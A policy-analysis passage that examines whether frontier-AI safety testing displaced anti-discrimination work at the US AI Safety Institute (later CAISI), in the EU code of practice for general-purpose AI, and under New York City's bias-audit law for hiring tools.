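Two days before the speech, President Biden had signed an equally broad executive order. Among other things, he told the Justice Department's civil rights division to coordinate enforcement of anti-discrimination law in cases involving AI, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights advocacy group. Much of the technical work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department that writes guidelines and runs tests but doesn't punish anyone. The new institute became part of NIST.

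NIST already knew how to audit for bias. In 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, its scientists tested 189 facial recognition algorithms and found that many of them falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

### The letter to Raimondo

On 18 March 2024, 21 organisations wrote to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, asking for NIST to keep doing this kind of work. CDT and Data & Society, a research institute, led the group. The other signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the technology arm of the AFL-CIO union federation, Consumer Reports, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. Some of them belonged to the consortium of outside organisations that NIST had set up to help the new institute. Data & Society presented the letter as a response to interest in speculative "existential" risks among some people in government and industry.

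CDT's *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future* (2024) listed harms that its signatories thought NIST might neglect, from racially biased medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about benefits to civil rights abuses by police. They praised NIST's record and did not claim that it had dropped anything, but they worried about what might come next because it had quickly hired specialists in novel risks while its budget was shrinking. They urged Raimondo to ensure that the new concerns did "not overshadow the many well-known harms". This forecast of displacement was more careful than most of the complaints from 2023 because it specified the agency, the scarce resource and the work at risk.

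The signatories asked for a "sociotechnical" measurement method, in which testers study a system's outputs and how it interacts with people and institutions. For the CV-screening model, an auditor would compute the impact ratio and then watch what managers do with the shortlist. They argued that the same approach helps with security, because an attacker may get into a network as easily through a careless employee as through a flaw in the code.

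They also called the methods for dealing with present harms "evergreen", because if NIST learned to test systems before release, monitor them afterwards and repair the damage, it could apply the same practices to future dangers. This argument is reasonable for procedures but weaker for the tests themselves, since present harms and future dangers need different specialists to test for them.

In a footnote, the signatories repeated a complaint that three Democratic and three Republican leaders of the House Science Committee had sent to NIST's director in December 2023. According to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), they were worried about NIST's plan to fund outside research on AI safety. They said the field's findings were "often self-referential", and that its researchers disagreed about basic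 definitions and did not revise their work enough in response to expert criticism. The members warned that good tests for AI trustworthiness could take years to develop, and they asked NIST to choose recipients openly and on scientific merit.

The committee objected to bad science, and its objection would apply equally to a sloppy bias audit. Its leaders still wanted the institute funded. Two months later, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, who had both signed the complaint, asked for another $10 million to establish it, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, joined them (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

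In April 2024 more than 80 companies, universities and campaign groups asked Congress to fund all of NIST's AI work. The five organisers (Federation of American Scientists, 2024) included the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the consumer rights group Public Knowledge, which said that supporters came from "across the AI policy spectrum". In that budget fight, at least, people worried about extinction and people worried about consumers tried together to increase the total funding.

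### What the institute tested and what NIST wrote

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their models before release. The institute and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The testers examined what both models could do in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and they tried to get past the Anthropic model's safeguards. On a public set of 40 hacking tasks, o1 completed 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The testers did not report whether either model treated men and women, or Black and white people, differently. The institute also set up a taskforce with defence, energy and homeland security officials to test models for national security risks.

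Biden was still president. A year after Harris had promised the full spectrum, the institute's published tests covered one end of it.

Other NIST staff did work on bias. In July 2024 they published a profile of generative AI risks to accompany the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The profile lists "Harmful bias and homogenization" as one of 12 risks, which also include privacy and help with chemical or biological weapons. It suggests that companies compare a system's performance across demographic groups, but NIST did not make those comparisons itself or require companies to make them.

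The programme closest to what the signatories wanted was ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which NIST launched in May 2024. ARIA's testers check a system against set requirements, have people attack it, and watch ordinary users try it under realistic conditions. This is roughly the sociotechnical method the letter described. But in the pilot, testers applied it to chatbots that discussed television shows without giving away the plot, planned meals or helped travellers. The same design could be used for a bias audit, such as testing whether a benefits chatbot serves speakers of African American English as well as it serves other people.

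None of this is displacement in the strict sense. NIST kept reporting facial recognition accuracy by demographic group after the institute opened, and the profile and ARIA were new. Pre-release testing of frontier models was also new, and it left out bias from the start. The signatories were right that novel risks would dominate the institute, but by the end of 2024 there was little sign that older work had shrunk as a result.

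### "Ideological bias"

Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of returning to office in January 2025 and soon signed his own, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In early March, NIST sent the members of its consortium a new research agreement. The old one had encouraged them to look for discrimination by gender, race, age or economic status, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. In the new one, NIST asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

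NIST also removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", though accounts differ on where it removed them from. Biometric Update reports that NIST told scientists to take the terms out of their objectives altogether. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, writes that they disappeared from the list of skills expected of members. Smith's narrower account fits the skills list NIST has published since.

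Smith, who runs a responsible AI programme at Berkeley, objects that people can measure bias in AI. She and her colleagues sent ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. When the text was in a variety other than standard American or British English, the answers showed 9% worse comprehension, 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning content. An official may make the political judgment that such gaps don't matter, but the gaps exist either way. Her study also shows that academics were auditing a leading chatbot for bias while the institute was not.

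The new wording had its effect through what NIST asked for and what partners thought NIST would welcome, though it doesn't forbid anyone from measuring those gaps. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

For a few weeks it seemed that the institute might close. In February news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, starting with employees still on probation, who included most of the institute's staff because it was so new. Meyer (2025) points out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the cuts could have ended the institute. Its director had also just announced her departure.

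On 3 June 2025, less than four months after Kyle renamed the British institute, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the US institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he called it "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" and complained that others had used national security as a disguise for censorship and regulation. Yet the mandate he gave it was largely about national security and did not include discrimination. Its staff would reach voluntary agreements with developers, test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and examine foreign models for hidden back doors and "malign foreign influence".

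The tests from 2024 would fit easily under this mandate. In September 2025 the institute published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Its staff measured hacking ability and resistance to misuse. They also tested the slant of the models' answers by counting how often each model repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often as the American ones.

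### A bias group that doesn't study discrimination

In May 2026 NIST revived the consortium, which had more than 280 member organisations, and dropped "safety" from its name too. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups, including one on "bias and limitations of generative tools" and one on chemical and biological security. One might think from that list that bias had returned with equal standing.

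NIST describes the Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) group as a joint effort with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Its members are to work on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. Analysts need to know if a model's reasoning is skewed, but nobody in the group has been told to find out whether a model discriminates against Black applicants.

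NIST says it is restarting the consortium's earlier chemical and biological group, with much the same subject. A third group will help build a toolkit for ARIA, so the sociotechnical programme has survived the change of government, at least formally.

The list of skills that NIST wants from members has changed in a similar way. The October 2026 version asks for expertise in governance, workforce skills, economic analysis and "security vulnerabilities", among other things. It doesn't include fairness or responsible AI, or the "socio-technical methodologies" that were on the list in 2023. It also uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI", because Trump ordered agencies in late September to change the term. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA officials hurrying to obey the same order.

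Security remains part of the administration's newer plans. In January, Government Executive (2026) reported that the institute's job within NIST's part of the administration's technology policy was to carry out security analyses of leading frontier models. In October, soon after technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" with 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to AI. Its work will include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Yes, we will make that change*.

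### Did frontier testing cause this?

In March 2025 the Trump administration removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the same document, probably because it disliked them as Biden-era terms. If concern for safety had displaced concern for fairness, one would expect "AI safety" to have stayed.

Republicans had said as much before they took power. The National quotes the party's 2024 platform, which promised to repeal Biden's order because it imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI, and to support development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". The phrase "human flourishing" also appears in the agreement that NIST sent to its consortium, which clearly links the platform to the change in the agency's instructions. Trump's motives are therefore better documented than Kyle's, which have to be guessed from the timing.

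His government went further in July 2025, when it told NIST to strike climate change, misinformation and diversity policy from the AI Risk Management Framework, according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*. In an order signed the same day, Trump told agencies not to buy chatbots with partisan bias, a category that included diversity, equity and inclusion. Michigan Public (2025) quotes the order as calling these ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI"; Harris had tried to widen the meaning of "existential". The administration removed climate change and diversity from the framework because it objected to them, not because tests for bioweapons had displaced them.

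But "they removed both" is accurate only for the spring of 2025. Most of the safety work later returned under the heading of security, though the word "safety" did not. Neither the word "fairness" nor the work on it came back. Hostility to anti-discrimination policy, combined with fear of China and of cyberattacks, explains this difference well, while general hostility to AI oversight can't. That combination would have produced the same result even if the institute had never tested a model for pathogens.

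Critics can reply that frontier testing had already done its damage by narrowing what safety meant in practice, so that no one was there to defend fairness when a hostile government took office. The institute's record gives this some support. By January 2025 it had published tests of hacking and biology but none of discrimination, so there was no series of bias results whose end people would notice.

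Some of the institute's allies also defended it without mentioning fairness. When layoffs were expected, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China". In i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), a group of organisations defended NIST's AI work to Lutnick by arguing that it kept America ahead and had begun in Trump's first term. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* records that when the institute was renamed in June, Carson's organisation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission". That mission can't have included fairness if it continued under Lutnick's mandate.

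These people may simply have been choosing arguments that a Republican administration would listen to. That is sensible lobbying, and it doesn't show that they would have given up fairness in exchange for the institute. Fairness also had its own defenders, though they lacked influence over this government. CDT spoke up for the institute in February 2025, and in March researchers published a statement affirming the scientific consensus that AI can worsen discrimination. A year later, 18 civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, commented on NIST's draft guidance for testing language models. According to EPIC (2026), one of the 18, they praised the effort and asked NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement, with separate tests for fields such as housing and lending.

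The administration singled out the Risk Management Framework for revision, although it was NIST's broadest document and had covered harmful bias from the beginning. This is a bigger problem for the critics' claim that a narrow definition of safety doomed fairness, because fairness should then have been safer wherever NIST had defined the risks broadly. A full programme of bias tests at the institute would have been a larger target. But it might have left behind published results and trained staff, which are harder to remove than a line in a list of skills, so the narrow start probably did do some harm.

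It is hard to establish how much bias work the consortium did before 2025 because, as FedScoop notes, NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or results. Members are unlikely to provide much information either. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST gives them a fixed statement about their membership, says they should make no other public statements about the consortium, and asks to review their op-eds before publication.

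## Fundamental rights in the EU code for general-purpose AI

The European Union had a statute, the AI Act, so nobody there could drop bias simply by giving an institute new instructions, as Kyle had done. The Act, in force since August 2024, names fundamental rights among the things that the most powerful AI models can endanger. Yet between November 2024 and March 2025, the independent experts whom the European Commission had appointed to write a code of practice changed large-scale discrimination from a risk that developers of those models would always have to assess to one they could leave out.

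### What the list of risks decides

The Act reserves its strictest rules for models with "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on them. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce them. The code provides a checklist of these risks because the Act doesn't have one. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to comply with the Act, so they will mostly test for the risks it lists.

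The list also limits what outside assessors must examine. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains that under the March 2025 draft, assessors had to examine the systemic risks the developer had identified but didn't have to look for any it had missed. If the developer hadn't identified discrimination as a systemic risk, an assessor could finish the job without comparing how the model treats men and women.

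### Three drafts

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed discrimination last among six types of risk. Akin's *EU AI Act in Action* names them: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and large-scale illegal discrimination. Signatories would have had to base their risk assessments on this list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

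CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of CDT, objected to both the position and the wording. It argued that "large-scale" might lead developers to neglect small minorities, whom equality law exists to protect, and that "illegal" would leave out grounds of discrimination that EU law doesn't fully recognise, such as poverty. It also argued that developers have limited capacity, so money they spend on speculative dangers is unavailable for addressing documented bias. It saw no clear evidence that current models added much to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

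That judgment about hacking has held up poorly, given how fast scores rose in the UK institute's tests. The point about budgets doesn't depend on that judgment, but it applies mainly to small developers, as CDT Europe partly concedes. Large developers such as OpenAI can afford to test for both.

In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which was open for comment until mid-January 2025, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) kept large-scale illegal discrimination among five risks that developers had to treat as systemic. They warned that companies building on a model might end up "transferring illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems". They put other threats to fundamental rights in a second tier of "additional risks for consideration", including privacy violations, surveillance, and sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults.

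The drafters also published the considerations behind their choice of the five, including whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess it. They evidently thought discrimination satisfied both well enough.

The drafters changed their minds within three months. Oliver and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cuts the compulsory list of systemic risks to four and commits developers to "selecting" the systemic risks that are significant enough to need further work. According to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), discrimination had joined privacy and sexual abuse images on the second list, whose label had changed from "additional" to "optional". Laura Caroli had helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer, and her two co-authors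 belonged to the working group that commented on the drafts.

Because of the new label, developers had to define risk tiers only for the four compulsory risks, including a tier they would consider unacceptable. For discrimination, they no longer had to name a level of bias that would stop them from releasing a model.

### Does discrimination belong to whoever uses the model?

CDT quotes the drafters as writing that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The other parts of the Act were its rules for AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. The other laws were the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and two laws on digital platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

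This division makes sense because whether a model discriminates depends partly on how people use it, and its developer can't know the impact ratio at a particular employer. The Act therefore puts "high-risk" duties on the companies that make and use systems for purposes such as hiring, lending and policing.

CDT reviewed the named laws and found gaps in each. A product can contain a frontier model without counting as high-risk. If it is high-risk, its maker must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving users information, and these may not include a bias that another company trained into the model. Among the organisations that use high-risk products, only public authorities and some private bodies must assess the impact on fundamental rights.

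The GDPR protects personal data, and regulators were still working out how it applied to AI models. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so this requirement covers a model developer only if it also runs such a service. The Digital Markets Act does not require any assessment of fundamental rights.

The division of labour also leaves evidence about bias with model developers rather than with the companies that need it to prevent discrimination. Under the March draft, developers would have had to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but they wouldn't have had to show those records to companies building on the model. A firm selling CV-screening software would have had to prevent discrimination, while OpenAI or Google kept the information that would help it do so.

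Critics also argued that fixing a fault once, in the model, is better than fixing it in every product. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle that uses them. European regulators do in fact approve each type of car as well, but this strengthens her case, because checking the engine doesn't remove the need to check the car.

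Some biases originate in the model itself. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models statements in African American English and in standard American English, and asked the models to judge the people who might have made them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. An employer's cut-off does not cause this bias, and the model's developer could test for it before release.

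### What the Act's definition allows

The drafters' second argument was legal. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On this reading, discrimination is a real harm but doesn't belong in a chapter on systemic risk, because far simpler software can discriminate too.

The drafters took this restrictive phrase from the Act itself. But recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of such risks. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024) quotes another passage from the same recital, about the spread of "discriminatory content". A recital can't override an article, but it would be odd for legislators to illustrate a definition with examples that almost never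 meet it.

Some of those legislators said they had meant something broader. On 25 March 2025, negotiators of the Act, including the Parliament's lead members and the Spanish presidency, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. In their view, a model's reach alone could make a risk significant. The letter, written a year after the Parliament's vote, has no legal force, but the negotiators knew what they had agreed to.

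The Act supports them in one respect, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk partly because of how many users it has. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek says it trained R1 with too little computing power to cross the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it. Under the March draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the code and ignored R1's bias.

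Critics also disputed the factual claim that discrimination has little to do with advanced capabilities. CDT cites the finding by Hofmann and colleagues that larger models could understand African American English better and yet be more prejudiced against its speakers. This shows that a bias can grow with capability, but not that only frontier models have it, so it doesn't refute the drafters' strict reading. But the drafters chose that reading, since they had considered the same words from the Act when they wrote the second draft and had kept discrimination on the compulsory list.

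### Why the list got shorter

The chairs' explanation of the third draft suggests a more practical reason. According to CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Virkkunen from late March 2025, the chairs wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by adopting an approach that "many companies are already using". The approach came from frontier safety frameworks, in which companies set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous.

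The letter's signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs mentioned made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's frameworks omitted bias. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online. The Future Society, a non-profit that has pressed for strict rules on frontier models, also signed, so the criticism did not come only from groups focused on present-day harms.

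This is better evidence of displacement than anything in the British or American cases, because it shows how displacement could happen without anyone moving money. Companies had designed their frameworks around weapons, hacking and loss of control, and most left out discrimination. The drafters wanted a code that these companies would sign, so they modelled the official risk assessment on these frontier auditing frameworks.

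Industry pressure probably mattered too. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that one participant at a drafting workshop spoke of the need to reduce requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. Companies that dislike regulation would have opposed a longer list whatever was on it. Their opposition explains why the drafters wanted to cut something, but not why they cut discrimination and kept loss of control. Not every company preferred that choice, either. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, comments from a firm that hosts openly available models, criticises the compulsory risks and asks for more attention to immediate concerns.

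The loss was in what the code would require. The code was still a draft, so nobody had yet audited a model for bias under it, and developers remained free to run bias tests for their own reasons.

### The text of July 2025

The final code partly reversed the March change. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has four "specified systemic risks" that a signatory must always assess:

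- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents".
- **Loss of control:** "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems".
- **Harmful manipulation:** "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

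Discrimination comes up only indirectly, in the fourth risk, manipulation, which mentions exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics. That covers a model that helps someone deceive voters by playing on their religion, but none of the four risks covers a model that marks applicants down for their religion.

But developers must also consider risks beyond those four. They start by "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". The list has to draw on five broad types, one of them "risks to fundamental rights", and the examples under these types include non-discrimination, privacy and sexual images of children. Developers then analyse the nature and sources of each risk, which can include "discriminatory bias", and identify which risks are systemic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise reads the final code, which no longer uses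 the word "optional", as expecting developers to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

The requirement that had caused the trouble remained. The first "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose a developer lists unfair hiring as a possible risk of its new model, then drops it on the grounds that much weaker models discriminate too, so the risk isn't specific to frontier models. The developer can claim to have followed the procedure without testing the model on any paired CVs.

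A second developer might read the dialect study and decide that its model's greater ability makes the bias worse in a new way. It would then have to write scenarios of how the harm could unfold, evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and monitor the model after release. It would also generally have to give independent evaluators free access, and it couldn't retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they followed certain rules. These duties all depend on the developer's own judgment about the bias, and the developer would have to pay for the work.

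The code is also looser about how much bias is too much. For the four specified risks, developers must set measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. For any other risk, including bias, they may use a different criterion if tiers don't suit it. This is sensible in principle, because bias is a tendency, which a scale of capabilities measures poorly. But a developer could also choose a very lenient criterion.

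### The 2026 delay

The drafters had left discrimination to the high-risk rules, which did not yet apply. Under the original timetable, makers and users of hiring, credit and policing systems would have had to follow these rules from 2 August 2026. On the same day, the Commission would gain the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

The EU then amended the AI Act through a law called the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company that sells CV-screening software therefore has sixteen more months before the Act obliges it to examine its training data for bias. If the developer of the model inside the software has decided, under the code, that discrimination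 isn't a systemic risk, neither company has a duty under the Act to check for it during those months.

Discrimination is still illegal. EU equality law has covered employers for more than twenty years, and applicants can sue whether or not software made the decision. But they have to suspect discrimination first, and most rejected applicants never see how anyone else scored. The high-risk duties were meant to make companies look for discrimination before anyone applied.

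The drafters could not have known about the delay in March 2025, because the Commission did not propose it until that November. But they knew the duties were more than a year away, and keeping discrimination on the compulsory list would have been an easy precaution.

Frontier auditing is harder to blame for the delay to the high-risk duties. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and governments wanted to lighten the burden on business. Neither problem was caused by testing models for bioweapons risks. The delay probably matters more than the wording of the code to people turned down by a biased system, because the high-risk duties cover the systems that make decisions about them.

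Lawmakers treated some of the downgraded risks more strictly than others. In the same Omnibus they banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of children or intimate images of people who haven't consented. These were among the harms the joint letter had accused the drafters of making optional. Kyle had made a similar choice in Britain.

### What the Commission can ask developers

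Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order developers to reduce a risk, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers aren't limited to the four specified risks. Signatories already have to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, how they assess risks, so it can ask a developer why it decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk.

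Developers must also report serious incidents, which CDT points out can include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI Office could learn of a biased model through these reports, but rejected job applicants seldom know which model scored their CVs, and the model's developer seldom knows about them.

How hard the AI Office presses on discrimination depends partly on its staff and priorities. When the final code came out, the chairs of the safety chapter called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, within a team of 200 for the whole Act. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute edition, they also urged the Commission to publish enforcement priorities stating that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They mainly wanted to spare companies whose models are no longer among the most advanced. But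 if the Commission took that advice, a frontier developer could argue that the duties don't cover biased hiring, because older models are biased too.

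## New York City's bias audit law and what became of it

The EU postponed its requirement that companies check hiring software for bias before any company had to comply. New York City had already made bias audits compulsory. The city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, five weeks after the statement on extinction risk. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Compulsory bias audits and frontier audits started within months of each other, which makes the city a good place to look for displacement.

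### What employers have to do

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool. The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law doesn't require anyone to check for bias by age, disability or pregnancy.

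The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool selects Black applicants at half the rate of white ones can keep using it as long as the employer publishes the figure. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city confirms in its guidance that employers need not act on the results. As Wright and colleagues describe the theory, publicity would lead applicants to avoid employers with bad results and employers to look for fairer tools.

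Many tools only give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median, the middle score of everyone in the sample. This can hide large gaps among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The employer would publish an impact ratio of 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92, which suggests little disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 130 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.07 / 0.13 = 0.54.

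Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city also left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

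A company that interviews everyone a model scores above a cut-off clearly has to get an audit. A company that uses the same model but has a manager weigh the score equally with the applicant's experience and references does not. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants can't see how much the score counted.

The law puts the obligations on employers because a city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers rent these tools, so usually neither they nor the auditors they hire can inspect the training data.

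Industry lobbying helped produce the narrow definition and the omission of age, disability and pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) bases this finding on a study of the public comments the city received while writing its rules. The city issued the final rules in April 2023, the month Sunak announced his Frontier AI Taskforce, so the lobbying took place before any government had a team to test frontier models.

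### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list made up largely of organisations that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned toward professional jobs.

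The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Some of the 391 employers had no vacancies in New York at the time, but even among the 267 with vacancies there, only about 5% had posted an audit report.

The study can't show that the other 95% were breaking the law. An employer with no public audit report might not use such a tool, might use one but have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might have paid for an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these employers apart. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers to check the findings, 26 answered, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York.

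Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some other employers had also moved away from the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Some audits may therefore be missing because fewer employers were using algorithms to screen people, which a critic of these tools might count as a success.

Employers also have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues estimate at a maximum of $547,500 a year. But publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit that could cost far more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

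The published results look suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet the auditors in the companion study thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. If both are right, employers with bad results are not publishing them.

### What the audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and collected every audit they could find, 116 in 44 reports. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An audit can contain many ratios and needs only one low one to count toward the 53%, so this result conflicts less with the earlier finding than it seems to. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

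Neither figure is very reliable, though, because many of the audits were poor. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the auditor lacked this information for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change the results. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 200 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 200 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 270 / 1,200 = 0.225, and the ratio would be 0.75.

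On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the share could be 28%. The true share is probably below 28%, but nobody can calculate it from what employers publish.

Auditors may use test data if there are too few real applicants for a meaningful result, and some created applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group, so such an audit would make almost any tool look fair.

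The law also permits auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and some of the results were identical. Gerchick and colleagues think these results probably came from the same analyses. Because of pooling, someone applying to JetBlue may learn very little about how JetBlue treats its own applicants.

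The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. This is the closest thing to a measured decline in the city's bias audits. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tools or put their reports somewhere harder to find. Others may have stopped paying for audits, since there was little risk of a fine.

### How the city enforced the law

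The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also deals with unpaid delivery workers and hidden hotel fees, is responsible for enforcing the law. The department told the city council that it had not received a significant number of complaints about the law and promised to continue its "education-first approach". When Gerchick and colleagues published in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action.

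The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In findings published in December 2025, he called the enforcement "ineffective". His staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department. The lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

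The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had written an enforcement workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but they didn't use the workbook or consult the office when deciding whether a company had broken the law.

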